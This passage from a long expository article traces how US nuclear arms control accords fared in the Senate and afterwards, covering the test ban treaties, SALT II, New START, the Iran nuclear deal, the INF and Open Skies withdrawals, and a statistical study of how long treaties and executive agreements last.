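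Bush's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty ended Article I's ban on a missile defense of the whole country. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on such a defense, now called Golden Dome. The Congressional Research Service notes that it could affect future arms control talks with Russia and China.

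## Treaties the Senate delayed or rejected

Several later nuclear treaties had much more trouble in the Senate than the ABM Treaty. Nixon signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the size of underground tests, in July 1974, but it did not enter into force until December 1990. President Carter signed SALT II, the planned successor to the Interim Agreement, in 1979, and the Senate never voted on it. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, and the Senate rejected it in 1999. The United States still kept to the main limits of all three treaties for years.

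### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

In March 1974 Henry Kissinger and Andrei Gromyko agreed to seek a ban on nuclear explosions above a size they would decide later. American negotiators flew to Moscow expecting a few days of technical discussions but produced a treaty in five weeks, according to Ifft's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a recollection by the delegation's deputy head.

The treaty allowed underground tests of up to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine 1993), the director of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100. Kissinger raised the figure overnight because Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150. The limit would not apply until 1976, so both militaries had almost two years to test larger warheads first. A companion treaty,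 signed in May 1976, set the same limit for individual explosions for peaceful purposes such as digging canals, so that neither side could disguise a weapons test as engineering.

In 1976 both governments said they would observe the limit until they ratified the treaty. But the treaty required them to exchange data on past tests and the geology of the test sites only at ratification, so they began observing the limit without the information they had agreed they needed to check compliance.

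Seismologists estimate a test's size from the waves it sends through the earth. The American formula was *m* = *A* + *B* log *q* + *c*, where *m* is the measured magnitude, *q* is the yield in kilotons, *A* and *B* are constants derived from earlier tests, and *c* corrects for the rock beneath the site. The hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of the signal, so the same explosion looks larger in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested. Without a correction, the Nevada formula put an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska at 300 kilotons. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific advisers accepted that estimates of Soviet tests needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested. For most of the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

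Officials also misdescribed the uncertainty that remained. Seismic estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, so 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and it was just as likely to measure 600 or above. Ifft, who is more cautious about the Soviet record, writes that nobody outside Russia knows whether the Soviets ever exceeded the limit, and that the United States may have done so by accident.

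The Senate twice failed to finish considering the treaties, partly because some members doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests. But presidents also had reasons to wait. Carter wanted a complete test ban and feared that if the Senate voted on the smaller treaty, opponents would attach conditions that blocked a complete ban. Reagan opposed further limits on testing and demanded better verification first. Van der Vink and Paine argue that this demand was mainly meant to delay a complete ban. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, but he and van der Vink also quote a Pentagon official who described the same strategy soon after leaving the Reagan administration.

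In 1986 Reagan offered the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, step-by-step talks on limiting tests if they first agreed on new verification rules for the 1970s treaties. The Americans favored CORRTEX, a method in which inspectors lower a cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The explosion crushes the cable, and how fast it is crushed indicates the yield. At a joint experiment in Nevada in August 1988, the CORRTEX reading for an American test was 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while the reading from Soviet seismic instruments was 140. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that year that well-calibrated seismic methods could be about as accurate as CORRTEX.

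Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed the new verification protocols on June 1, 1990, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The protocols allowed both methods and on-site inspection of tests above 35 kilotons. With the Cold War ending and the main objection answered, the Senate approved both treaties unanimously on September 25. The vote on the companion treaty was 98 to 0 (Voteview's *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 562*). The treaties entered into force on December 11.

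The 1963 and 1972 accords took longer to negotiate than to bring into force once signed. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty took five weeks to negotiate and more than 16 years to bring into force. Between 1976 and 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union carried out about 500 underground explosions while saying they were observing the treaty's limit. The new inspection rules were then little used. Soviet experts measured two American tests before the United States stopped testing in 1992, and American experts never measured a Soviet test under the treaty because the Soviet Union had already stopped testing.

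### SALT II

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on June 18, 1979. The treaty set equal ceilings, as Senator Henry Jackson had demanded in 1972. Each side could have 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. No more than 1,320 of these could be either launchers for missiles with several independently aimed warheads or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. The treaty was to last through 1985.

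Jackson and Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, had predicted in May that the Senate would amend the treaty, which would have required new talks with Moscow (Papers Past's *Carter has uphill fight ahead over S.A.L.T. II*). Critics argued that the treaty let the Soviet Union improve its missiles in ways the United States could not reliably detect. Many also thought a Soviet lead in nuclear weapons would make Moscow bolder elsewhere. Oyos (1996), in *Jimmy Carter and SALT II*, adds that Carter was politically weak by then and that Vietnam and Watergate had made Congress less willing to defer to any president. The White House promised more spending on conventional forces, partly to win the military's support for the treaty.

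Robert Byrd, the Democratic majority leader, visited Brezhnev in July 1979. Their exchanges grew tense over verification, according to Brumage's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty*. In September, news of a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba hurt SALT II's chances. In late October, Byrd said he was inclined to vote for the treaty and predicted a vote by the end of the year (Guidry, 1979, *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd*). But the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, and on January 3, 1980, Carter asked Byrd to delay the debate.

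It is uncertain whether the treaty would have passed without the invasion. Oyos considers the outcome too close to call. Edward Rowny, a general who had testified against the treaty, says in *Edward L. Rowny*, an oral history published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, that it had already been "dead in the water for several months". Reagan later said it had been heading for defeat. Both men had opposed the treaty, so their recollections deserve some caution.

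Carter asked only for a delay, so the treaty stayed before the Senate. Under international law, a government that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join. In 1980 Carter announced that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement (account reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists). After the 1980 election Carter urged Reagan to honor the treaty's terms (Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note*). In 1982 Reagan adopted his policy of not undercutting the SALT accords (Federation of American Scientists).

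The limits had real effects. An aide to Senator Dale Bumpers, who supported the limits, said the Soviets had dismantled more than 500 missiles and bombers to comply and the Americans had dismantled 48, according to the Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact*. In 1985 Reagan had a missile submarine dismantled to stay within the limits. But the Soviet Union, which had about 2,500 launchers and bombers in 1979, never reduced them to the 2,250 that the treaty would have required. The treaty also left room for growth in warheads. By Reagan's count, the number on Soviet ballistic missiles rose from about 7,000 to more than 9,000 after the signing.

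Reagan ended the US policy of observing the unratified SALT II treaty on May 27, 1986. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1986), he accused the Soviet Union of deploying a forbidden new missile, the SS-25, and of encrypting test data that the United States needed for verification. He added that the treaty would have expired five months earlier even if the Senate had approved it. On November 28 the Air Force put into service its 131st bomber equipped for cruise missiles, which took the United States over the treaty's limit of 1,320. Britain, West Germany, Canada and the Netherlands objected. A month earlier, congressional leaders had dropped an attempt to force Reagan to comply, so as not to embarrass him before a summit with Gorbachev.

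### The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, including those the threshold treaty allows. Clinton signed it on September 24, 1996, and sent it to the Senate a year later. On October 13, 1999, the Senate rejected it, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against.

Opponents of the nuclear test ban, most of them Republicans, argued that it would make American warheads harder to modernize and that other countries would cheat without being caught. Medalia (2009), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, notes that the debate was partly about whether the United States could maintain its weapons without testing them. Supporters replied that the ban would hold back other countries more than the United States. A witness at a U.S. Senate hearing said that a country could build a crude bomb without testing it, as the United States had done with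 the Hiroshima bomb, but would struggle to design one small enough for a missile.

Clinton had offered safeguards modeled on Kennedy's, including a large program to maintain warheads without nuclear explosions. But the 1963 safeguards had guaranteed that the laboratories could keep testing underground, and in 1999 Clinton could offer nothing comparable. Shortly before the vote, 62 senators signed a letter asking to postpone it, but the Republican leadership went ahead.

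The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty did not win even a simple majority in the Senate, so a congressional-executive agreement with the same terms would probably have failed there too. American ratification alone would not have brought the treaty into force, because 44 named countries must all ratify it. Nine of those ratifications are still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

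### The testing moratorium up to 2026

The United States had stopped testing before Clinton signed the treaty, because Congress had passed an ordinary law. Gorbachev announced a one-year halt in October 1991, and France stopped testing in April 1992. President Bush tried to head off legislation by limiting American tests to six a year, but in September 1992 Congress imposed a moratorium until July 1993. The law allowed at most 15 tests after that and none after 1996 unless another country was still testing. Clinton extended the moratorium and never used the 15 tests.

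Every president since has continued the halt, including those who opposed the treaty. In January 2002, officials said that George W. Bush's administration still opposed the treaty but would continue to observe the moratorium, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). Self-interest helps explain this. By the same brief's count, the United States had conducted 1,030 tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China 45, so the United States had less to learn from another round than China did. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification but never had the votes. Donald Trump's first administration refused to seek approval of the treaty but said it would not test unless necessary to keep the arsenal safe and effective.

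In October 2025 Trump wrote that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright denied that the government planned any explosions, and none had taken place by late September 2026 (Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). Russia also threatened to resume testing, and both Russia and China deny Trump's claim that they have been testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Korovina reported in September 2026 that Russian officials blame the United States for the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty's failure to enter into force.

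The United States accuses China of conducting a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the seismic data inconclusive. The CTBT's monitoring network already operates, but inspectors cannot demand to visit a suspicious site until the treaty is in force. The US government has meanwhile tried to improve its own detection. In *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, Trevithick (2026) describes an experiment that used conventional explosives to imitate a nuclear test in a cavity that muffles the shock.

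If the United States resumed testing, the 1963 and 1974 treaties would still limit it to underground explosions of no more than 150 kilotons.

### The Senate and the Duma in 1997

By the late 1990s, treaties were awaiting approval in Moscow as well as Washington. *The Duma-Senate Logjam on Arms Control* (Bunn and Rhinelander, 1997) tries to explain why. George Bunn had been the first general counsel of the US arms control agency, and John Rhinelander, also a lawyer, had advised the delegation that negotiated the ABM Treaty.

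The Soviet legislature had approved whatever its leaders signed, but the new Russian parliament could refuse. Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin both faced legislatures controlled by their opponents, and many members distrusted the other country and cared more about domestic problems. The Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, resented NATO's plan to admit Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. It also objected to the cost of START II, a 1993 treaty under which Russia would have had to build new single-warhead missiles to keep up with the United States.

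Disputes over one treaty also delayed others. Many in the Duma would not accept START II unless the ABM Treaty survived, while some Republican senators wanted to end the ABM Treaty and could do so by blocking amendments to it. The Senate had made Clinton promise to submit those amendments in exchange for action on other treaties. START II never entered into force. Bunn and Rhinelander correctly doubted that the Senate would approve the test ban before 2000. They noted that chemical manufacturers had lobbied for the convention against chemical weapons, whereas no industry had a similar reason to support a test ban.

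They proposed three substitutes to use until the politics improved:

1. reciprocal unilateral measures, in which each government announces its own restraint and expects the other to respond;
2. written political commitments;
3. executive agreements on matters that require no legislative vote.

Their best example of a political commitment was the 1986 Stockholm accord, which required European countries, the United States and Canada to announce large military exercises and admit inspectors. Reagan had insisted that the accord be only politically binding but include verification. For the test ban, they suggested that the five established nuclear powers promise not to test while the treaty might still enter into force.

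Congress keeps some control over all of these steps. For example, when the Senate approved START II in 1996, it required the president to consult senators before making deep nuclear cuts outside that treaty.

### The withdrawals of 1991

Bunn and Rhinelander's strongest example was a pair of announcements in the autumn of 1991, when the Soviet Union was close to collapse. On September 27 President Bush said the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from Europe and all of those on its surface ships. It would also dismantle more than 3,000 warheads and take its bombers off alert. On October 5 Gorbachev responded by promising to remove short-range nuclear weapons from Soviet ships, gather those in outlying regions at central bases, dismantle many of them, and take about 500 long-range missiles off alert. Yeltsin later confirmed the pledges.

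The exchange took eight days, and no legislature voted on it. Bunn and Rhinelander note that the 1961 statute on arms limits did not prevent nonbinding announcements. The matter was urgent because the Soviet republics where many of the weapons were stored were about to become independent. By 1997 the United States was confident that Russia had moved all the warheads back to its own territory.

The 1991 pledges to withdraw short-range nuclear weapons included no inspections, and talks on monitoring the destruction of warheads had stalled, so the United States was unsure what Russia had done with its weapons. A senior Pentagon official reported that Russia had made "far less progress" than the United States and probably had about ten times as many short-range nuclear weapons. The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review listed the pledges among the commitments Russia was violating.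 In 2023 Russia announced that it had begun moving short-range nuclear weapons into Belarus, which reversed part of the original withdrawal.

The pledges therefore worked best as an emergency measure. They moved thousands of weapons faster than a treaty could have, and for three decades after the transfers ended, Russia was the only former Soviet republic with any on its territory. They did much less to guarantee that Russia would destroy the weapons or keep them within its borders.

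An executive agreement from the same period had a better record on destruction. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from Russian weapons, enough for roughly 20,000 warheads, to be diluted for reactor fuel. Inspectors could check that the uranium came from weapons, and Russia earned money from each delivery. The last shipment arrived on schedule in 2013. The agreement combined legal force, inspection and payment, so it is unclear how much each contributed to its success.

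### Legal force and observance

| Accord | Signed or announced | Legal status | Observance without legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | July 3, 1974 | In force December 11, 1990 | Both sides said they kept to the limit from 1976 |
| SALT II | June 18, 1979 | Never in force | Main limits until November 1986, with disputed breaches |
| Short-range weapons pledges | September–October 1991 | Never legally binding | Withdrawals carried out; Russian destruction unverified |
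| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | September 24, 1996 | Not in force | No confirmed American, Russian or Chinese test since |

Governments can evidently observe an accord for years without legal force, as the Soviet Union did in the 1980s when it kept within most of SALT II's numerical limits. Legal force does not guarantee observance either, since the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk violated the ABM Treaty while that treaty was in force. SALT II held up for much the same reason as the expired Interim Agreement, which was that each side could respond in kind if the other broke the limits. Observing the limits also required little sacrifice. Schlesinger had secured a nuclear test threshold that suited the American weapons program, and SALT II let both arsenals grow.

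Legal force made more difference to verification. The threshold treaty's data exchange and the comprehensive ban's inspections could not begin until the treaties entered into force. Without the data and inspections, the United States made accusations that neither side could settle, and opponents could cite the resulting doubts as a reason not to ratify. Negotiators can avoid this problem by providing for inspections in an accord that is not legally binding, as the Stockholm accord did, or by writing a treaty so that data exchanges begin at signature.

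Whether an agreement is legally binding also affects how a government can leave it. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice, but Reagan could have exceeded the unratified SALT II's limits the day he announced he would no longer follow them. He waited six months only because the 131st bomber was not ready.

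## New START and the Iran nuclear deal

President Obama reached two major nuclear accords by different routes. New START, which he signed with Russia in 2010, was an arms-limitation treaty that the Senate approved. The 2015 deal that restricted Iran's nuclear program was an unsigned political commitment. New START stayed in force for the full 15 years that its text allowed, while the United States left the Iran deal after less than 28 months of operation. This suggests that Senate approval protects an accord, though not completely. Donald Trump, who left the Iran deal, also withdrew from two treaties that the Senate had approved.

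### The Senate fight over New START

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It replaced the 1991 START treaty, which had expired in December 2009. American inspectors lost access to Russian bases when the old treaty expired, and delay in the Senate prolonged the gap in inspections.

Russia had some influence over the legal form of such accords. According to the Congressional Research Service, George W. Bush intended to cut American nuclear forces without a treaty and put the cuts into one in 2002 only after Russia insisted.

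Obama signed New START on April 8, 2010, and sent it to the Senate in May. Senate committees held more than 20 hearings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). Many of the objections concerned missile defense. The treaty's only restriction on missile defense was a ban on converting offensive missile launchers to hold interceptors, which the United States had no plans to do. But Russia had issued a unilateral statement that the treaty could survive only if the United States did not expand its missile defenses, and the Heritage Foundation's *Advice and Consent?* treated this as the treaty's most serious drawback. Other senators wanted limits on short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia had far more. Senator Mike Enzi, whose home state of Wyoming has a missile base, complained that the administration had not promised to keep all 450 missile silos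 or shown senators the full negotiating record.

Congress had begun to set conditions for approving New START before Obama signed it. A 2009 defense law required him to submit a plan for modernizing the nuclear arsenal along with any successor to START. His plan called for $180 billion over ten years, with $80 billion for warheads and the laboratories and factories that support them and $100 billion for missiles, submarines and bombers. In November 2010 the administration offered about $4 billion more for the weapons complex. Jon Kyl, the Arizona Republican who had led the bargaining, still voted against the treaty.

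The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty 14–4 in September, but the full Senate did not take it up until after the November elections. On December 22 the Senate consented by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favor. Some Republicans had wanted to wait for the new Congress, but the administration had good reason to refuse, because three of the 13 were about to leave the Senate and the Democrats and their allies were about to fall from 58 seats to 53. If every returning senator had voted the same way in January, the treaty would have had 62 votes and needed five more from the newcomers.

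Supporters defeated every amendment to the treaty's text because Russia would have had to agree to the change. They accepted additions to the Senate's own resolution instead. The committee's version had 10 conditions, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 111-6*. The final resolution, printed in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), had 14. Before the treaty could enter into force, Obama had to certify that:

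- he intended to modernize or replace all three parts of the nuclear force (bombers, land-based missiles and submarines);
- he intended to speed up the design of two weapons facilities and seek full funding for them;
- the United States would seek talks with Russia on short-range nuclear weapons within a year;
- the United States would continue to develop and deploy missile defenses, a policy he also had to communicate to Russia.

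The Senate also declared that presidents could make further arms reduction agreements only as treaties, repeating its position from the 1990s. Russia's parliament responded with its own declarations, including one that Russia could withdraw if American defenses undermined its deterrent. The Senate voted 258 days after New START was signed, and the treaty entered into force on February 5, 2011, 303 days after signing.

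The conditions had uneven effects. In 2012 the administration postponed one of the two facilities, a plutonium laboratory in New Mexico, and later dropped the design. It could do this because Obama had certified only that he intended to build the facility. Three administrations tried and failed to negotiate limits on short-range weapons. But the modernization program grew, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that operating and modernizing the nuclear forces could cost more than $95 billion a year. Obama would have had to replace many of the aging missiles and submarines even without the treaty, but it gave senators an occasion to get his commitment in writing.

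### Extension, suspension and expiry

The United States and Russia both reached New START's limits by the February 5, 2018 deadline. The treaty was due to expire three years later unless they agreed to extend it for up to five years. The first Trump administration wanted a broader agreement that would include China and cover all Russian warheads. In 2020 it tried and failed to negotiate a short extension with Russia.

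President Biden took office 16 days before New START was due to expire. On his second day, his administration announced it would seek the full five-year extension, and the two governments completed it by exchanging diplomatic notes on February 3, 2021. Biden did not need another Senate vote because the treaty the Senate approved in 2010 already allowed for an extension. Russia's parliament had to pass a new law, which it did in a day.

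Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. Russia stopped exchanging data and attending consultations but said it would respect the limits on weapons. The State Department called the suspension "legally invalid" and took countermeasures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). The treaty gave Washington legal grounds for its complaint but no means of getting inspectors back into Russia. Without inspections, the US government could say only that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, an assessment quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

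The treaty could be extended only once, so by 2025 the governments needed a new accord to keep the limits. In September Putin proposed that both sides observe them informally for another year, without verification. Trump said this sounded like a good idea but never formally replied. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI-Led Delegation Advances U.S.-China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue in Beijing* suggested an interim executive agreement that would keep parts of New START during negotiations. The 1961 statute on arms limits would have required Congress to approve such an agreement if it had included the warhead limits. An agreement covering only data exchanges and notices could probably have avoided a vote.

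New START expired on February 5, 2026. Trump wrote that day that the United States should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending it. According to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026), American and Russian officials had reportedly discussed observing the limits for another six months. On February 11, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators in 2010, warned senators that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could if both gave up the limits.

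Talks on a replacement had not begun by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Their joint statement contained no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association (2026, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*). It also gave no timetable, and Putin said no one would be forced to comply with it (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). China, with just over 600 warheads, has less reason to accept limits than Russia and the United States, which are each thought to have more than 5,000 (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on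 nuclear risks*).

### Why Obama left the Iran deal nonbinding

On July 14, 2015, Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. For 15 years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below weapons grade, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. It would also remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges and admit international inspectors. In return, the other parties would lift sanctions related to its nuclear program.

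When asked at a House hearing that month why the deal was not a treaty, Secretary of State John Kerry said that getting treaties through the Senate had become "physically impossible". Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway quote his answer in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* as an example of a wider trend. They argue that presidents are drawn to political commitments because the executive branch considers itself free to make them on almost any subject without asking Congress. Ladha had already concluded in *Whither the Treaty?*, written before the Iran deal, that domestic politics generally determines the legal form of American arms control accords.

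Kerry's answer was candid but incomplete, because the deal's content also made a nonbinding form possible. New START limited American weapons, while the Iran deal limited only Iran's program, so the statute on arms limits did not apply. The United States owed Iran relief from sanctions, and the sanctions laws already allowed the president to waive them, so Obama could carry out the American side without new legislation. But he could not repeal those laws, so his successors would have to keep renewing the waivers.

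### The senators' letter and the review law

On March 9, 2015, during the talks, 47 of the 54 Republican senators published an open letter to Iran's leaders. Tom Cotton of Arkansas organized it. The senators wrote that they would regard a deal without congressional approval as a mere executive agreement, which the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen". They added that Obama would leave office in January 2017, while many of them would remain in the Senate for years.

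Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, replied that revoking the deal would violate international law. That would have been true of a binding executive agreement, but Kerry told senators two days after the letter that the administration was not negotiating a legally binding plan. The next president would therefore be even freer to leave than the Republicans had claimed.

Congress also wanted a formal say. Senator Bob Corker, a Republican who had not signed the letter, had introduced a bill in February to let Congress review any deal. Obama threatened to veto it but gave way when the Foreign Relations Committee unanimously approved a revised version in April. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act passed the Senate 98–1, with Cotton opposed, and the House 400–25. It covered any nuclear agreement with Iran, legally binding or not. Obama had to send Congress the text and could not waive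 statutory sanctions during a review period, which lasted 60 days for a text submitted in midsummer. During that time Congress could pass a resolution of disapproval, which would have taken away his power to waive them.

Thirty-four senators can block a treaty. Under the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015, the same number could save the Iran deal by voting to sustain Obama's veto of a resolution of disapproval. Obama did not need to use his veto, because opponents in the Senate could not end debate on the resolution. On September 10 they won 58 of the 60 votes they needed, and two further attempts also failed. The next day the House rejected a resolution approving the deal, 162 to 269.

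The deal did not have enough votes to survive as any other kind of agreement. Only 42 senators supported it, 25 fewer than a treaty would have needed, and it lacked the ordinary majorities required for a congressional-executive agreement. The arrangement also benefited members of Congress, who could vote against the deal without becoming responsible for its collapse. *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko* (Cohen 2019) reports a similar suggestion from Margaret Taylor, a former lawyer for the Senate committee's Democrats, that congressional leaders sometimes accept such agreements because they want the president to bear the full political consequences.

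The Iran deal took effect in stages. The United States began lifting sanctions on January 16, 2016, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps. That was 186 days after the governments agreed on the text, compared with 303 days for New START. The process was quicker without the need for Senate consent, but congressional review took two months, and much of the remaining time went to physical work in Iran.

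### The withdrawal of 2018

Trump campaigned against the deal. After he took office, the review act required him to tell Congress every 90 days whether Iran was complying and whether sanctions relief remained justified. Under the sanctions laws, he also had to renew the waivers every few months to keep the deal going. Trump certified the deal twice but refused in October 2017, which gave Congress 60 days to restore the sanctions under a fast procedure that prevented a filibuster. Republicans controlled both houses but let the 60 days pass without restoring the sanctions.

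On May 8, 2018, Trump announced that the United States was leaving the Iran nuclear deal and would reimpose sanctions. He objected that the limits on enrichment would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. International inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Trump did not have to claim a violation, wait through a notice period or consult Congress.

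Iran had no legal claim under the deal, so when it sued the United States at the International Court of Justice that July, it relied on a 1955 treaty of friendship between the two countries. In October the court ordered the United States to exempt humanitarian goods and aviation safety from the sanctions. The 1955 treaty, which the Senate had approved, allowed Iran to sue but gave it little protection, because the administration announced the same day that it would end the treaty.

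Iran stayed within the deal's main limits for about a year after the United States withdrew, then began to exceed them in July 2019. By 2021 it was enriching some uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. American forces bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Britain, France and Germany brought back United Nations sanctions that September. In 2026 the United States and Iran were at war.

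Obama did not submit the Iran deal to the Senate as a treaty, which postponed much of the resistance to it. Opponents had majorities in both houses in 2015 but could not stop him. Three years later, President Trump agreed with them and could end the deal without Congress. New START needed the Senate's approval in 2010, so Obama had to win votes for it then by making concessions on nuclear modernization and missile defense.

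### The INF and Open Skies withdrawals

The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of ground-based missiles, had no expiry date, and nearly all senators had voted for it. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating it by testing, and later deploying, a ground-launched cruise missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied this, but the NATO allies came to support the accusation. The treaty also left China free to build such missiles. In 2017 Congress authorized research on an American missile of the same class. The Trump administration gave the required six months' notice in February 2019 and withdrew on August 2 without seeking a vote in Congress.

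The Trump administration's withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty met more resistance. The administration complained that Russia was restricting observation flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia. Many European allies also criticized Russia but wanted the United States to stay, because they relied on the flights more than it did.

Congress had tried to slow a withdrawal through its defense authorization act of December 2019, which required the Secretaries of State and Defense to notify Congress at least 120 days before the United States gave notice to the other members. They also had to certify that leaving was in the national interest and that they had consulted the allies. The administration ignored the waiting period and gave notice on May 22, 2020. In September, four months later, the Justice Department issued an opinion that Congress could not impose such a delay. The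 withdrawal took effect on November 22, and no court ruled on the dispute.

The missing 120 days may have mattered a great deal. If the administration had notified Congress on May 22 and waited, it could not have given notice of withdrawal until September 19, and the withdrawal would have taken effect in March 2021. By then Biden, who had criticized the decision as a candidate, was president and could have canceled the notice without a new Senate vote. Instead he inherited a completed withdrawal. Rejoining might have required the consent of 67 senators. In May 2021 his administration decided not to try, citing Russia's violations, and Russia left the treaty that December.

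### Did ratification protect New START?

Trump faced all four accords in his first term.

| Accord | Legal form | Other party's compliance | Outcome in Trump's first term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran deal | Political commitment | Inspectors reported that Iran was complying | US left, May 2018 |
| INF Treaty | Treaty | US and NATO accused Russia of deploying a banned missile | US left, August 2019 |
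| Open Skies Treaty | Treaty | US accused Russia of restricting flights | US left, November 2020 |
| New START | Treaty | US certified that Russia was complying | US stayed but did not extend |

Comparing the Iran deal with New START gives some support to the view that ratification made the difference. Iran and Russia were each complying with their accord, and Trump disliked both accords, but he left only the Iran deal, which the Senate had not approved. The other party's behavior therefore cannot by itself explain the Iran withdrawal, although it helps explain why Trump left the other two treaties.

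But the accords differed in more than legal form. New START was due to expire soon after Trump's term ended, so he could let it run out. Leaving early would have freed Russia to add warheads to missiles that could reach the United States and ended inspections that military commanders valued. General John Hyten, who commanded American nuclear forces, told senators in 2019 that the treaty gave him insight into Russia's arsenal. Leaving the Iran deal carried less immediate military risk, and Trump expected renewed sanctions to produce better terms.

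Thirteen Republican senators voted for New START, while none supported the Iran deal. The two-thirds rule partly explains the difference, because it forced Obama to bargain for Republican votes. That bargain still had some influence in 2018, when Corker and the Democrat Robert Menendez both said at a hearing that support for nuclear modernization depended on continued arms control. But New START may also have been easier for Republicans to support even without the bargain. It continued a kind of agreement that earlier Republican presidents had signed, while the Iran deal gave sanctions relief to a government that most Republicans wanted to isolate.

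New START's last five years depended more on who was president than on the Senate's 2010 vote. If Trump had won the 2020 election, the treaty might well have expired after ten years or received only a short extension. Ratification helped because senators had already approved the extension clause, so Biden could extend the treaty within two weeks of taking office. If the clause had required new Senate consent, he would have needed at least 17 Republican votes in those two weeks.

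## Does the form itself make agreements last?

The accords described so far are too few and too varied to show whether a Senate vote makes an agreement last longer. The hotline memorandum and the Incidents at Sea Agreement have lasted more than half a century without one, while the ABM Treaty lasted less than 30 years. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (*American Journal of International Law*, 2019), the legal scholar Julian Nyarko statistically compares nearly 8,000 American agreements. He estimates that a typical executive agreement made in 1982 had a 50 percent chance of breaking down by 2012, compared with 15 percent for a similar treaty. Two of the three responses in the journal's online companion question whether the difference shows that treaties are stronger commitments.

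### How Nyarko measured durability

The State Department publishes an annual list, *Treaties in Force*, of the binding agreements it considers still in effect, including executive agreements as well as treaties. Nyarko studied the 7,966 listed agreements that the United States had signed and brought into force between 1982 and 2012. About 5 percent were treaties. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended when a companion guide recorded that it had dropped off the list. About 20 percent of all the agreements ended during the study, after an average of 7.3 years.

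Treaties and executive agreements tend to cover different subjects. Treaties made up 94 percent of extradition agreements, 17 percent of human rights agreements and 1 percent of defense agreements. Nyarko therefore used statistical controls to compare agreements on similar subjects, with the same partner country and under the same president. Some versions also controlled for divided government and the president's support in the Senate. Treaties lasted longer in every version.

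Nyarko included these controls to test whether presidents used treaties only out of habit in certain fields, or only when they had the votes. If either explained the difference, the controls should have removed it, but they did not.

### A small example of survival analysis

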